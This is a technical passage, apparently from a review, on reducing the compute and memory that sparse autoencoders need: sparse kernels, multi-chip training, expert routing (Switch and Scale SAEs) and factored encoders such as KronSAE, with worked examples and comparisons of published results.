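This makes the speedup depend on the batch as well as the dictionary. *Speeding up JumpReLU SAE inference with custom Triton*, a post about a decoder kernel written in OpenAI's Triton language, gives timings for 65,536 latents with 64 active. The kernel was 12.8 times faster than dense multiplication for a batch of 32 tokens, but only 7.7 times faster for 256. The speedup grows with dictionary width, because the dense decoder reads more weights while the sparse one reads the same number. At a batch of 32, it rose from 1.5 times with 4,096 latents to 22.5 times with 131,072. The sparse kernel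 is slower than dense multiplication when too many latents are active. With 4,096 active out of 65,536, it ran at 0.6 times the dense speed.

Speed also depends on how the weights are laid out in memory. GPUs read contiguous memory most efficiently, but the usual layout of the decoder matrix spaces each latent's d weights M entries apart. Gao and colleagues stored the matrix transposed, so that each latent's weights are contiguous.

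Finding the active latents also takes time. JumpReLU dictionaries activate a different number of latents for each token, so the program has to list the active ones before it can decode. With this step included, the 12.8-fold speedup in the Triton post drops to between 1.9-fold and 7-fold. The slowest version counts the active latents exactly, so the CPU has to wait for the GPU. The fastest reserves a fixed number of slots per token and silently drops any latents that don't fit. The post also lists speedups of 2.5-fold to 14-fold on public dictionaries. These probably describe the decoder step alone, since an unchanged dense encoder would normally limit the speedup of a full forward pass to about twofold.

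TopK fixes the number of active latents in advance, but the program still has to select them from M scores. In the Flash-SAE timings, PyTorch's encoder took 4.9 ms longer than its decoder for the same number of multiplications, and this selection probably accounts for much of the difference.

### Splitting a dictionary over 512 chips

OpenAI's 16-million-latent dictionary needed communication between chips as well as fast kernels, because the top k latents had to be chosen across all 512 of its parts at every step. The chips did this with an all-gather, in which each one sends its candidates to all the others.

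Any one part might contain all of a token's top k latents, so finding them exactly would require k candidates from every part. Gao and colleagues instead limited each part to a capacity factor of 2, which usually means twice its even share. With k = 64 and 8 parts, for example, the even share is 8 and the limit is 16. The exchange then carries 128 candidates instead of 512, and a token loses latents only if more than 16 of its top 64 are in the same part.

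Two common ways of training a large language model on many chips were no use here, because they rely on the model having many layers and an SAE has only an encoder and a decoder. One gives each chip different layers, and the other gathers the weights layer by layer as they are needed. Having so few layers also left few chances for the chips to communicate and compute at the same time.

Large batches, such as OpenAI's 131,072 tokens, reduced the overhead because the chips did more arithmetic between exchanges. On GPT-2 small, batch size made little difference to the error at convergence once the team had adjusted the other training settings, but it substantially affected the error reached with a fixed amount of compute.

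Gao and colleagues report that a naive implementation can be an order of magnitude slower than theirs at the largest scales. This speedup is larger than the sixfold saving in arithmetic, so part of it must come from lower memory use and less communication.

### Later implementations

Kernels published since then have added little for an ordinary TopK dictionary. In *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets*, Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) built the error calculation into OpenAI's decoder kernel. With 65,536 latents and k = 128, this cut the time for a training step by 5%, from 10.48 to 9.92 ms, and peak memory stayed at about 6.4 GB.

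The gains are larger for cross-layer transcoders, whose latents read from one layer and write to the outputs of that layer and all later ones. Most of their weights are in the decoder. For a 36-layer model, a cross-layer transcoder has 36 encoder matrices and 666 decoder matrices, so the dense encoder is only about 5% of the forward pass. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, timed training steps for one on 128 GPUs:

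- The baseline took 1.025 seconds. It split both the encoder and the decoder by latent, so each chip produced a partial reconstruction and the chips had to add these together.
- Splitting the decoder by output dimension instead, and exchanging only the active latents, cut the step to 0.552 seconds. The decoder multiplication was still dense.
- Skipping the zeros as well brought it down to 0.355 seconds, 2.9 times faster than the baseline.

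Much of the improvement therefore came from moving less data, before the program skipped any multiplications. The final speedup is also far below what the operation count would allow with such a small encoder.

Sparse decoding can even be slower than dense decoding during part of a training run. In *CLT-Forge*, a library for training cross-layer transcoders, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) found that sparse decoding was faster only below about 20 active latents with 16,384 latents per layer, and below about 100 with 65,536. The library starts with dense decoding and switches to sparse decoding once few enough latents are active.

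### Does any kernel avoid the dense encoder pass?

All of these kernels still score every latent, but some avoid storing all the scores. Flash-SAE's encoder is a fused kernel, a single program that both computes the scores and selects the top k, so it doesn't write the full list of 65,536 scores to memory. The project's own page, also titled *Flash-SAE* (2026), describes the encoder gains as modest, which fits the 6% in the timings. The memory saving would matter far more at 16 million latents, where the scores for a large batch took 4.4 TB in the worked example, but the published timings stop at 65,536 latents.

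chanind-goodfire also saves memory, but takes longer to do it. The program works through the dictionary in blocks of 65,536 latents and recomputes the widest intermediate results when it needs them again. With 524,288 latents on an H100, this cut peak memory from 44.6 to 22.9 GiB and lengthened the step from 0.26 to 0.35 seconds.

Using less precise numbers reduces the time and memory the dense work takes, but this is another constant-factor saving because every latent still gets a score. In the same tests, at 262,144 latents, 16-bit weights with an 8-bit optimizer state used 45% of the memory of full precision and ran 1.41 times faster. Quality on a standard classification benchmark hardly changed. But on one kind of rare input with unusually large activations, the reconstruction error was 23 times that of full precision. Rounding the optimizer's numbers up or down at random reduced the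 error to about twice that of full precision and added about 1.6% to the step time.

Skipping encoder rows requires a different dictionary. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) assigned each latent of a transcoder to a neuron in the model and let it activate only when that neuron was among the most active in its layer. The program can then ignore the latents of all other neurons. The restriction raised the unexplained variance by 0.026. The gain in speed may be smaller than the saving in arithmetic, because each token needs a different scattered set of encoder rows and the encoder could run into the same memory problem as the sparse decoder. Routing groups of tokens to the same block of latents could avoid this, because the tokens in a group can share fetched weights.

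## Does routing inputs to small expert dictionaries save compute?

Routing divides the arithmetic in a training step by roughly the number of experts, a reduction well beyond the sixfold limit of sparse kernels. A small extra network picks one block of latents to score for each activation vector, so the other blocks need no arithmetic for that token. The resulting dictionary is worse than a dense one of the same width. There is also little evidence yet that routing shortens training. The one routed SAE with published training times took about 10% longer than a control that scored sixteen times as many latents.

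### Mixture-of-experts routing

The idea of routing inputs to experts comes from language models. An ordinary network uses every weight to process every input. A mixture-of-experts layer contains many separate subnetworks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them, so the layer can hold far more weights without doing more arithmetic per token.

In *Switch Transformers*, Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021) at Google simplified this design by sending each token to only one expert. Earlier researchers had conjectured that a router could learn only if it sent each token to at least two experts, so that training could compare them. Using one expert kept the model's quality, reduced the routing work, and let the team train models with up to a trillion weights.

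Routers send different numbers of tokens to different experts, but chips work best with fixed-size batches. Fedus and colleagues therefore gave each expert a capacity equal to an even share of the batch times a safety factor. With 8,192 tokens, 32 experts and a factor of 1.25, each expert has room for 320 tokens. If the router sends 400 tokens to one expert, 80 of them go unprocessed, and if it sends 100 to another, padding fills the remaining 220 places. A dropped token in a language model skips the layer, but an SAE has no such bypass, so the token's reconstruction would be only the offset.

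### The Switch SAE, step by step

Mudide and colleagues combined this single-expert routing with the TopK autoencoder. Their Switch SAE divides M latents among E experts, each of which is a small TopK autoencoder with M/E latents of its own. It processes an activation vector x in three steps:

route: p = softmax(W_r (x − b_r))

choose: i = the expert with the largest p

reconstruct: x̂ = p_i × W_dec,i TopK(W_enc,i (x − b)) + b

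The router matrix W_r has one row of d numbers per expert, and b_r is a learned offset. Multiplying by W_r gives each expert a score. The softmax turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. Only the chosen expert then runs its encoder and decoder.

Adding a fourth latent to the toy dictionary can show this. Suppose expert 1 holds A = (1, 0) and D = (0.8, 0.6), expert 2 holds B = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.8), and the router's rows are (1, 0) and (0, 1). For x = (2, 4), the router scores are 2 and 4, and the probabilities are 0.12 and 0.88. The router selects expert 2, so the program scores only B, at 4, and C, at 4.4, and skips A and D. TopK keeps C, as before, and the output is 0.88 × (2.64, 3.52) = (2.33, 3.10).

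Scaling by 0.88 makes this reconstruction worse than the unscaled one, with a squared error of 0.91 instead of 0.64. Training can make up for this by lengthening C's encoder direction until C's score is 5.0. The scaling lets the router learn. A tiny change in the router's weights usually doesn't change which probability is largest, so picking the largest gives no gradient. Scaling the output by p_i makes the reconstruction error change smoothly with the router's weights.

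A router trained on reconstruction error alone might send most tokens to a few experts and leave the others idle. The Switch SAE therefore adds the load-balancing loss from *Switch Transformers*:

balance = α × E × (f_1 P_1 + f_2 P_2 + … + f_E P_E)

Here f_i is the fraction of the batch sent to expert i, and P_i is the average probability the router gives that expert. With two experts and uniform routing, the part after α is 2 × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 1. If expert 1 received 90% of the tokens with an average probability of 0.8, this value would be 2 × (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2) = 1.48. The f_i come from counting tokens and have no gradient, but the P_i do. The penalty on each P_i is proportional to f_i, so training lowers the probability of crowded experts the most.

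Mudide and colleagues set the balancing loss's weight α to 3, while Fedus and colleagues used 0.01. The two values aren't comparable, because the balancing loss is added to reconstruction error in the first case and to a language model's prediction loss in the second. In the Switch SAE, the balancing loss also improved reconstruction.

### How much arithmetic routing removes

Each of the six computations in a dense training step takes 2Md FLOPs per token. With one active expert, each works on a matrix with M/E rows instead of M, so it takes 2Md/E. The router has Ed weights and takes about 6 FLOPs for each. The total is

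routed training step = 12Md/E + 6Ed.

The second term is tiny for moderate E, so the saving is almost exactly E-fold. Adding sparse kernels reduces the first term to about 2Md/E, which is the chosen expert's dense encoder pass. *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (Kurochkin, Aksenov et al., 2025) shrinks that pass too by factoring the encoder inside each expert.

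Divided among 64 experts, the 16-million-latent example has 262,144 latents in each.

| Design | Dictionary training, FLOPs per token | Including harvesting | One A100, 40 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 8.2 × 10^11 | 8.4 × 10^11 | 17 years |
| Sparse kernels | 1.4 × 10^11 | 1.5 × 10^11 | 3 years |
| 64 experts | 1.3 × 10^10 | 2.7 × 10^10 | 200 days |
| 64 experts and sparse kernels | 2.2 × 10^9 | 1.6 × 10^10 | 120 days |

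The times assume that every design runs at the same number of FLOPs per second, which favors the routed designs. In the last row, harvesting accounts for 87% of the compute. Adding more experts would therefore save almost no compute for a single layer, though it could still help someone who trains many dictionaries from one harvest.

Routing keeps all 1.4 × 10^11 weights, so storing them with their gradients and optimizer state still takes 2.2 TB of memory and 28 chips. Routing does reduce the memory for scores, because each token is scored only against its chosen expert's latents. For a batch of 131,072 tokens, that memory drops from 4.4 TB to 69 GB.

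The layout also suits a dictionary that is too big for one chip. With one expert per chip, each activation vector travels to a single chip and its reconstruction travels back, so TopK needs none of the comparisons between chips that slowed OpenAI's 512-part dictionary. Because many tokens use the same expert, the chip can fetch that expert's weights once and reuse them, about 2,000 times per batch with 64 experts. But the other chips must wait for the one with the most tokens, so uneven routing wastes time even if no token is dropped.

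The router limits the saving. Its compute grows with the number of experts, E, while the experts' compute shrinks, and the total is smallest when E is the square root of 2M, where M is the number of latents. For 16.8 million latents, that means about 5,800 experts with 2,900 latents each. At this optimum, compute per token grows as the square root of M instead of in proportion to it. A routed dictionary could therefore improve the scaling exponent, but only if experts still perform well when each holds a small fraction of the latents. Some hierarchical dictionaries have no separate router and use broad parent latents to select which others to score.

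### Results on GPT-2 small

Mudide and colleagues ran most of their tests on the residual stream at layer 8 of GPT-2 small. Each run lasted 100,000 steps of 8,192 tokens, or about 820 million tokens. They compared the Switch SAE with TopK, ReLU and gated dictionaries. Gated dictionaries decide separately whether a latent is active and how strongly.

One set of runs was FLOP-matched, so all dictionaries used the same compute per token. Each expert was as wide as the whole dense dictionary, with 24,576 latents, so the Switch SAEs with two, four and eight experts had 49,152, 98,304 and 196,608 latents in total. All three had lower reconstruction error and higher loss recovered than every dense design at the same sparsity, and the results improved as the number of experts grew. The Switch SAEs also learned faster, taking fewer than 20,000 steps to reach the error that the TopK dictionary reached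 in 100,000.

In the width-matched runs, every dictionary had 24,576 latents in total. The Switch SAEs divided these among 16, 32, 64 or 128 experts, leaving between 1,536 and 192 latents in each. They were consistently worse than the TopK dictionary on both measures, but did well against the older designs given how little compute they used. The 16-expert version beat the gated dictionary on both measures with about a sixteenth of the arithmetic, and the 64-expert version beat the ReLU dictionary on both.

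To measure the saving at equal quality, which neither earlier comparison does, the team compared dictionaries of various sizes by their total compute. Switch SAEs reached the same error as TopK dictionaries with roughly a tenth of the compute. This is the most useful of the three results because it accounts for the extra latents a routed dictionary needs to reach the same error. Because error falls so slowly as compute increases, the saving matters mainly to a lab that wants a dictionary of the same quality with less compute.

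There is less evidence beyond this one site. The gains were weaker on the outputs of GPT-2's attention and MLP sublayers (the MLP is the part of each layer that holds the neurons). Gemma 2 2B was the only larger model tested, and only in a single test. The latents were about as interpretable as those of other SAEs.

All the compute figures come from a formula, and the team did not time the runs. A program that scores every latent and then masks the experts the router rejected would produce the same dictionary and save no compute. The tenfold figure is therefore an estimate of what a good implementation could save.

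### Why experts learn the same feature twice

Switch SAEs do worse than standard SAEs of the same width partly because their experts learn duplicate features. Suppose an activation contains one feature for text inside brackets and another for chemistry. If the router sends the activation to a chemistry expert, only that expert's latents are available, so the bracket feature goes unrepresented unless the chemistry expert has its own latent for it. Law and sport experts need their own bracket latents for the same reason, so features that occur in every kind of text end up with copies in many experts.

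Mudide and colleagues looked for such copies by comparing decoder directions. Between 5% and 10% of the latents in their Switch SAEs had a near-duplicate, while the TopK dictionary had none.

This seems too little to explain all of the lost quality. With GPT-2 small's width exponent of about 0.26, losing 10% of the latents should raise the reducible error by only about 3%. The count probably misses some duplication, since two experts could learn versions of a feature that are too different to meet the threshold. A chemistry expert's bracket latent might also write part of a direction common in chemistry, much as happens in feature absorption.

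Routing also rules out most combinations of latents. A TopK dictionary with 24,576 latents and k = 32 has about 2^349 possible active sets. If all 32 active latents must come from one of 32 experts with 768 latents each, there are about 2^193, only 32 times as many as for a TopK dictionary with 768 latents in total. But the number of possible sets does not fully explain performance. In the FLOP-matched runs, the eight-expert dictionary had only eight times as many possible sets as its TopK baseline, yet it was clearly better. Its gain must have come mostly from each expert's directions fitting the tokens routed to it.

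Duplicate latents make the autoencoder harder to interpret, even where reconstruction is good. A latent that seems to detect brackets will not activate on any token routed to another expert. To find every bracket, a researcher has to find the latent's copy in each expert and combine them.

### Scale SAE: several experts and one TopK

*Beyond Redundancy* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) proposed a design called Scale SAE to reduce this duplication. Its router picks at least two experts for each token. The chosen experts' latents all compete in a single TopK, so one expert might supply 20 of a token's 32 active latents and another 12. The reconstruction is the sum of the experts' outputs, each multiplied by its router probability.

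When several experts are active, a token about chemistry in brackets can use one expert for the chemistry feature and another for the bracket feature, so neither expert needs to duplicate the other's feature. Compute rises in proportion to the number of active experts, so Xu and colleagues made the experts smaller to compensate. They divided 24,576 latents among 64, 128 or 256 experts and activated 2, 4 or 8 of them respectively, so all three versions compute 768 latents per token. That count leaves out the router. By the same formula, a router for 256 experts would add about 17% to the compute of a dense training step on 768 latents, and one for 64 experts would add about 4%.

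The design may waste some of its k active latents, because TopK selects latents before the router's probabilities scale their scores. A high-scoring latent in an expert with a probability of 0.05 therefore takes one of the k places but adds only a twentieth of its score to the reconstruction.

The other new component, feature scaling, pushes the encoder directions within an expert apart. It computes the average of the expert's encoder rows and multiplies each row's deviation from that average by 1 + ω, where ω is learned:

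scaled row = average + (1 + ω) × (row − average)

For an expert with the rows (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the average row is (0.8, 0.4). With ω = 0.5, the rows become (1.1, −0.2) and (0.5, 1.0), and their cosine similarity falls from 0.6 to 0.28. In training, ω always converged to a positive value, which was larger when more experts were active.

Any benefit from feature scaling must come from making good encoder rows easier to learn, because an ordinary encoder can already represent the scaled rows. The benefit was largest where the design was otherwise unstable. With 16 active experts and very few active latents, error had risen sharply, and feature scaling lowered it by 10.9% on average for that set-up.

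Activating a second expert mattered more. In tests on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, versions with one active expert had high error and trained unstably, while those with two or more did much better and performed similarly to one another. Xu and colleagues also tested whether experts specialised by feeding the dictionaries 1,500 past-tense verbs. The verbs were spread widely over the experts when only one was active at a time, but a small group of experts handled most of them when several were active.

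The specialisation is incomplete. For the token "apples" in a sentence about fruit, the strongest latents in one expert represented plural nouns, countable nouns, plants and fruits. That expert seems to hold common features that other experts can then omit. Another expert had two latents for Apple the company, so duplicates remained even within an expert.

### What the Scale SAE percentages compare

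In their abstract, Xu and colleagues report 24% lower reconstruction error and 99% less redundancy than earlier routed SAEs. These figures show an improvement on the Switch design but don't include a comparison with dense dictionaries. Redundancy is the share of latents whose direction has a cosine similarity above 0.9 with that of another latent, so a 99% reduction means that almost all such near-copies disappeared. The measure doesn't cover looser overlap, such as two latents with a similarity of 0.8.

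In the main experiments, the error was 37%, 42% and 43% lower than that of the next-best baseline at 32, 64 and 128 active latents. These reductions are all larger than 24%, and they grew with the number of active latents, so the 24% may be an average that includes settings with fewer active latents.

To match the compute per token, Xu and colleagues gave the dense baselines only 768 latents, the same as the number of dimensions in GPT-2 small's activations. A dictionary of that size has no room for the extra directions that superposition predicts, so it is a weak baseline. Even so, the TopK dictionary and Scale SAE were close on loss recovered, measured on biomedical exam questions. The TopK dictionary was slightly better with four or fewer active latents, and Scale SAE was better with eight or more.

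The comparison omits a dense TopK dictionary with all 24,576 latents. Judging by the width exponent for GPT-2 small, going from 768 to 24,576 latents would remove about 60% of the reducible error. Even with its 37% to 43% cut in total error, Scale SAE might therefore have higher error than a dense dictionary of the same width, though this is a rough guess because the error floor is unknown. With sparse kernels, the missing run would take only about 4 × 10^7 FLOPs per token, compared with about 2.5 × 10^8 for a full forward pass of GPT-2 small.

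### Are small experts any better than a small dense dictionary?

Xu and colleagues also trained a Switch SAE with 32 experts of 768 latents each. It performed no better than the TopK dictionary with 768 latents, despite having 32 times as many. They attribute this to redundancy among the experts. If this result held in general, single-expert routing would save no compute, since a small dense dictionary would perform as well with the same amount of computation. That seems to contradict the clear gains that Mudide and colleagues found at equal compute.

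| Comparison | Experts × latents in each | Latents scored per token | TopK baseline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mudide and colleagues, FLOP-matched | 2, 4 or 8 × 24,576 | 24,576 | 24,576 latents | Switch better |
| Mudide and colleagues, width-matched | 32 × 768, among others | 768 | 24,576 latents | Switch worse |
| Xu and colleagues, Switch | 32 × 768 | 768 | 768 latents | Switch no better |
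| Xu and colleagues, Scale | 64 × 384, two active, among others | 768 | 768 latents | Scale better |

The experts in the two FLOP-matched Switch comparisons differ in width by a factor of 32, which could explain why the results disagree. Suppose that 500 features are so common that every expert needs a latent for each. They would fill 65% of an expert with 768 latents, leaving it little room to specialise, but only 2% of one with 24,576. If so, both results are right, and routing works only when experts are wide enough.

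But another result from the width-matched runs doesn't fit this account well. In those runs, Mudide and colleagues trained a Switch SAE with the same 32 experts of 768 latents, at the same layer and for the same number of steps, and it recovered more of the loss than a gated dictionary with 24,576 latents. It would be odd for a dictionary that good to do no better than a TopK dictionary with 768 latents. The results don't strictly conflict, because the two teams measured loss recovered on different text and Mudide and colleagues did not train a 768-latent baseline. But they raise the possibility that the Switch SAE in *Beyond Redundancy* was poorly trained. The instability that Xu and colleagues saw with one active expert also suggests this, and the learning rate, initialization or balancing weight could each cause it.

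Settling this would take one set of runs, all with the same code and text, that varies expert width from 768 to 24,576 and compares each Switch SAE with a TopK baseline as wide as one expert. The answer matters for very wide dictionaries because minimising their compute requires narrow experts. In the 16-million-latent example, compute is lowest with 5,800 experts of 2,900 latents each, which is within the disputed range. With 64 experts, each would have 262,144 latents, far above that range. If experts with only 2,900 latents do no better than a small dense dictionary, routing cannot achieve square-root growth in compute and saves only a constant factor.

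It is also unclear how Scale SAE would compare with a Switch SAE when both have wide experts. Scale SAE's advantage comes from reducing duplication, which may be a smaller problem with wide experts.

### Routing on a real clock

Language models give a first idea of how much time routing adds beyond its arithmetic. Fedus and colleagues timed a dense model and a 128-expert Switch model that did the same amount of computation per token on identical hardware. The dense model processed 1,600 examples per second and the Switch model 1,000. Moving tokens between chips, padding the experts' batches and running the router add time that a FLOP count doesn't include. The Switch model still reached a set quality in 63 hours, while a larger dense model needed 131.

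Bistras and Johnson (2026), in *The Router Already Knows*, published the only timings of this kind for a routed SAE. They studied Gemma 4 26B-A4B, a mixture-of-experts language model that sends each token to 8 of 128 experts in each such layer. Their dictionary uses the model's router instead of its own. Each expert has a bank of 512 latents, and when the model uses an expert, the program opens that expert's bank and keeps up to four latents. Each token therefore has 4,096 candidate latents out of 65,536 and activates at most 32. The dictionary reconstructs each expert's output separately, before the model adds the outputs together.

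To test whether the experts' identities carry useful information, the controls change how the program picks a bank but keep the same limit of 32 active latents per token.

| How the program picks a bank | Total latents | Candidates per token | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the model's expert | 65,536 | 4,096 | 0.518 |
| By the expert's rank in the router's choice (1 to 8), wide banks | 65,536 | 65,536 | 0.481 |
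| By rank, narrow banks | 4,096 | 4,096 | 0.458 |
| By expert, with identities shuffled for every text sequence | 65,536 | 4,096 | 0.387 |

Picking by expert gave the best reconstruction, although the wide control chose from sixteen times as many candidates. The shuffled control had the same structure but no stable link between experts and banks, and it did much worse. The gain therefore depends on each bank consistently receiving the same expert's outputs. These results don't establish whether dividing a dictionary is itself harmful, because none of the controls was a single undivided dictionary. Picking by expert had a larger lead in a harder version of the task, where the dictionary had to predict each expert's output from the layer's input. It explained 0.432 of the variance, against 0.371 for the best control.

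Some of this advantage comes from the model's design. Each expert's output in Gemma 4 can vary in only 704 of the 2,816 dimensions, so knowing which expert ran narrows down the possible directions. Bistras and Johnson did not measure how much of the advantage this explains. They also trained on only 10 million tokens, at one layer, and the wide control might catch up in a longer run. They did not train a Switch-style router on the same banks, so it is unclear whether the model's own routing is better than learned routing or just needs no extra compute.

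The expert-matched SAE scored a sixteenth as many candidates as the wide control but took 1.10 to 1.12 times as much chip time to train. The likely causes are sorting tokens into banks, running many small matrix multiplications and updating all the weights at every step, but Bistras and Johnson did not profile the program to check. They left it to later work to determine whether a fused kernel could turn the smaller operation count into a speedup.

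Even a perfect implementation of routing would have saved only about a third of the total compute here. Gemma 4 uses about 4 billion weights per token, so harvesting activations from this layer, halfway up the model, takes about 4 × 10^9 FLOPs per token, while training the wide control takes 2.2 × 10^9. Routing could save much more at several million latents, where training the dictionary takes far more compute than harvesting, but no published routed SAE appears to have reached one million.

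## Can the weight matrices be factored or thinned?

Routing keeps every weight in the dictionary, so the 16-million-latent example still needs 2.2 TB of memory no matter how few latents the program scores. Two other designs change the weight matrices. KronSAE lets latents share encoder directions, which makes the encoder pass between about 1.3 and 7 times smaller in the versions tested. Expander SAEs set most entries of every encoder and decoder direction to zero. In tests, this cut the number of decoder values by up to 293 times, but lowered quality and did not make the dictionary faster.

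### Latents made from pairs of detectors

KronSAE, the design by Kurochkin and colleagues, divides the dictionary into h heads. Each head has m detectors of one kind and n of another, and each detector is a direction that gives the activation vector a score. The head forms a latent from every pairing of the two kinds, so it has m × n latents but only m + n encoder directions. If the two detectors in a pair score u and v, their latent is

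z = √(u × v) if u and v are both positive, and 0 otherwise.

TopK then keeps the k largest latents across all heads. The decoder is ordinary, with a full column of d numbers for each latent.

Suppose a toy head has detectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) of one kind, and (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6) of the other. For the activation x = (2, 4), the first kind score 2 and 4, and the second kind score 4.4 and −0.8. The two latents that use the negative score are zero, and the other two are √(2 × 4.4) = 2.97 and √(4 × 4.4) = 4.20. TopK with k = 1 keeps the larger. This head saves nothing because its four detectors give only four latents, but a head with four detectors of each kind would get sixteen latents from eight detectors.

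The square root keeps latents on the same scale as the activation. Without it, doubling the activation would quadruple every latent. In runs of 125 million tokens with 65,536 latents, explained variance was 0.845 with the square root and 0.833 with a plain product of the positive scores.

### Counting the saving

An ordinary encoder scores hmn directions and KronSAE scores h(m + n), so the encoder pass shrinks by a factor of mn/(m + n). The table gives four ways to build 65,536 latents.

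| Heads | m | n | Detectors to score | Encoder saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 2 | 4 | 49,152 | 1.3 times |
| 4,096 | 4 | 4 | 32,768 | 2 times |
| 2,048 | 4 | 8 | 24,576 | 2.7 times |
| 128 | 8 | 64 | 9,216 | 7.1 times |

This saving multiplies the sixfold saving from sparse kernels. In the 16-million-latent example, the encoder pass falls from 1.4 × 10^11 FLOPs per token to 6.9 × 10^10 with m = n = 4, and to 1.9 × 10^10 with m = 8 and n = 64. Including harvesting, one A100 would need about 21 months to process 40 billion tokens with the first setting and about 8 months with the second, compared with about 3 years using sparse kernels alone.

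Factoring adds little to a dictionary that already uses routing. In the example with 64 experts and sparse kernels, even an encoder that used no compute would save at most 13% of the total, because harvesting activations takes the rest.

The memory saving is smaller because the decoder stays at full size. The example's 2.2 TB falls to 1.7 TB with m = n = 4 and to 1.3 TB with m = 8 and n = 64. No choice of m and n brings it below 1.1 TB. The published method also computes a value for every latent before TopK, so the scores still take 34 MB per token.

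### What the KronSAE tests found

Kurochkin and colleagues trained most of their dictionaries on middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma 2 2B, using 32,768 to 131,072 latents and 125 million to 2 billion tokens. In FLOP-matched runs, KronSAE reconstructed activations about as well as a TopK dictionary of the same width, with fewer trainable weights.

Two details weaken this result. First, the comparisons show the best KronSAE from a sweep over m, n and h, and reconstruction was best with small m and many heads, where the saving is smallest. Second, matching FLOPs let KronSAE train on more tokens, but the FLOP count left out the compute needed to collect their activations. For 65,536 latents on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a dense encoder pass takes 2 × 10^8 FLOPs per token, while running the model up to its middle layer takes over 10^9. Unless the activations are already stored, the extra tokens therefore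 take more compute than the smaller encoder saves. However, KronSAE usually matched TopK in a test with 32,768 latents and equal numbers of tokens, so its performance doesn't depend on extra data.

The widest KronSAE dictionaries had 262,144 latents and were trained on small models from the Pythia family. The table gives explained variance after 125 million tokens for KronSAE with 512 heads and m = 8. The KronSAE encoder was 5.3 times smaller than the dense one at the lower width and 7.1 times smaller at the higher width.

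| Model | TopK, 65,536 | KronSAE, 65,536 | TopK, 262,144 | KronSAE, 262,144 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.905 | 0.896 | 0.903 | 0.899 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.870 | 0.856 | 0.867 | 0.862 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.843 | 0.827 | 0.847 | 0.846 |

The gap narrowed with width even though the saving grew, which is encouraging for very wide dictionaries. But the TopK dictionaries hardly gained from four times as many latents, and two of the three got slightly worse. They probably needed more than 125 million tokens, and the gap could widen again with enough training. Kurochkin and colleagues expect KronSAE to fall behind TopK at large budgets because it has fewer weights to train.

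KronSAE also reduced feature absorption. On Pythia-1.4B, the absorption score fell from 0.445 to 0.244 with 16 active latents and from 0.233 to 0.129 with 32. With 128, both designs scored below 0.01. The proposed explanation is that a specific latent can be active only where both of its broader detectors are, which should stop it from taking over a general concept. Alternatively, shared detectors may make it harder for the encoder to learn the exceptions that absorption requires. The experiments don't show which explanation is correct.

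The factored encoder also worked inside a Switch SAE with eight experts and a Matryoshka SAE, which nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones. In FLOP-matched runs with 65,536 latents, both reconstructed about as well as their unfactored versions. The factored encoder worked poorly with JumpReLU, where explained variance at 32 active latents was 0.790, compared with 0.813 for an ordinary JumpReLU dictionary and 0.814 for KronSAE with TopK.

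### Latents in a head are no longer independent

In an ordinary encoder, each latent has its own direction and can respond to anything. In KronSAE, m + n scores determine all m × n latents in a head. Take two detectors of each kind and write z_12 for the latent that pairs the first detector of one kind with the second of the other. When all four scores are positive, the latents satisfy

z_11 × z_22 = z_12 × z_21.

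If z_11 = 6, z_12 = 4 and z_21 = 3, then z_22 has to be 2, whatever the activation contains.

This rules out some combinations. Suppose a token involves the concepts for z_11 and z_22 but not those for z_12 and z_21. By the equation, at least one of z_12 and z_21 must be at least as large as the smaller of z_11 and z_22. So, ties aside, TopK can't keep both correct latents without also keeping a wrong one, which uses up one of the k places.

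Training can reduce the damage by changing which concepts share a head. Latents that share a detector, such as z_11 and z_12, can be active together without a third latent also being active. Kurochkin and colleagues designed the heads to hold related concepts. Over 5,000 texts, latents correlated more strongly with others in their own head than with those in other heads, and more strongly than in an untrained KronSAE.

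The restriction matters more in larger heads, which may explain why smaller ones reconstruct better. At 65,536 latents and 125 million tokens, heads with m = 2 and n = 4 explained 0.845 of the variance, compared with 0.835 for heads with m = 4 and n = 8. But the larger heads save more compute because they score half as many detectors.

The latents were easier to interpret than those of a TopK dictionary, according to automated scores, but the detectors behind them were harder to interpret. One detector in a Qwen dictionary responded to the suffix "-like", to compass directions and to spiritual matters. Pairing it with a detector for regions gave a latent for directional terms, and pairing it with one for spiritual concepts gave a latent for spirituality. Both pairings behave like a logical AND. But pairing it with a detector for specific names and abbreviations gave a latent for steroids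 and hormones, which neither detector would suggest. A researcher who wants to know why a latent activated may therefore have to interpret two detectors that each respond to several things.

### Product keys: one grid for the whole dictionary

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tested a more extreme factoring that uses product keys, a method for searching large memories inside language models. The method scores two lists of keys against the input. Each pairing of a key from one list with a key from the other indexes one slot, and the slot's score is the sum of the two keys' scores. *Fast-weight Product Key Memory* (2026) explains that searching a million slots this way requires only about 2,000 key scores.

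The program doesn't have to form all million sums either, because each of the k best pairs must use one of the k best keys from each list. It only needs to compare k² sums. An autoencoder with 16.8 million latents would need two lists of 4,096 directions. Its encoder pass would take about 2,000 times fewer FLOPs than a dense one, and the scores would take almost no memory.

Sums impose the same kind of restriction as products, since z_11 + z_22 = z_12 + z_21 before negative values are set to zero. In KronSAE the restriction applies only within a head of perhaps 16 latents, but here a single grid holds the whole dictionary, so it affects almost every pair of latents.

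EleutherAI tried product keys in transcoders, which predict an MLP's output from its input, training them for 0.3 billion tokens on three layers of the small model SmolLM2 135M. A product-key transcoder could have up to four times as many latents as an ordinary one and still train faster, and its latents were slightly more interpretable. But it needed more latents to reach the same error. The largest, with about 295,000 latents, took longer to train than ordinary transcoders that had lower error, partly because it needed smaller batches to fit in memory. The training curves suggested that longer runs would not close the gap in error, and the group was unsure whether the design was worth using.

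### Expander SAEs: a few entries per decoder column

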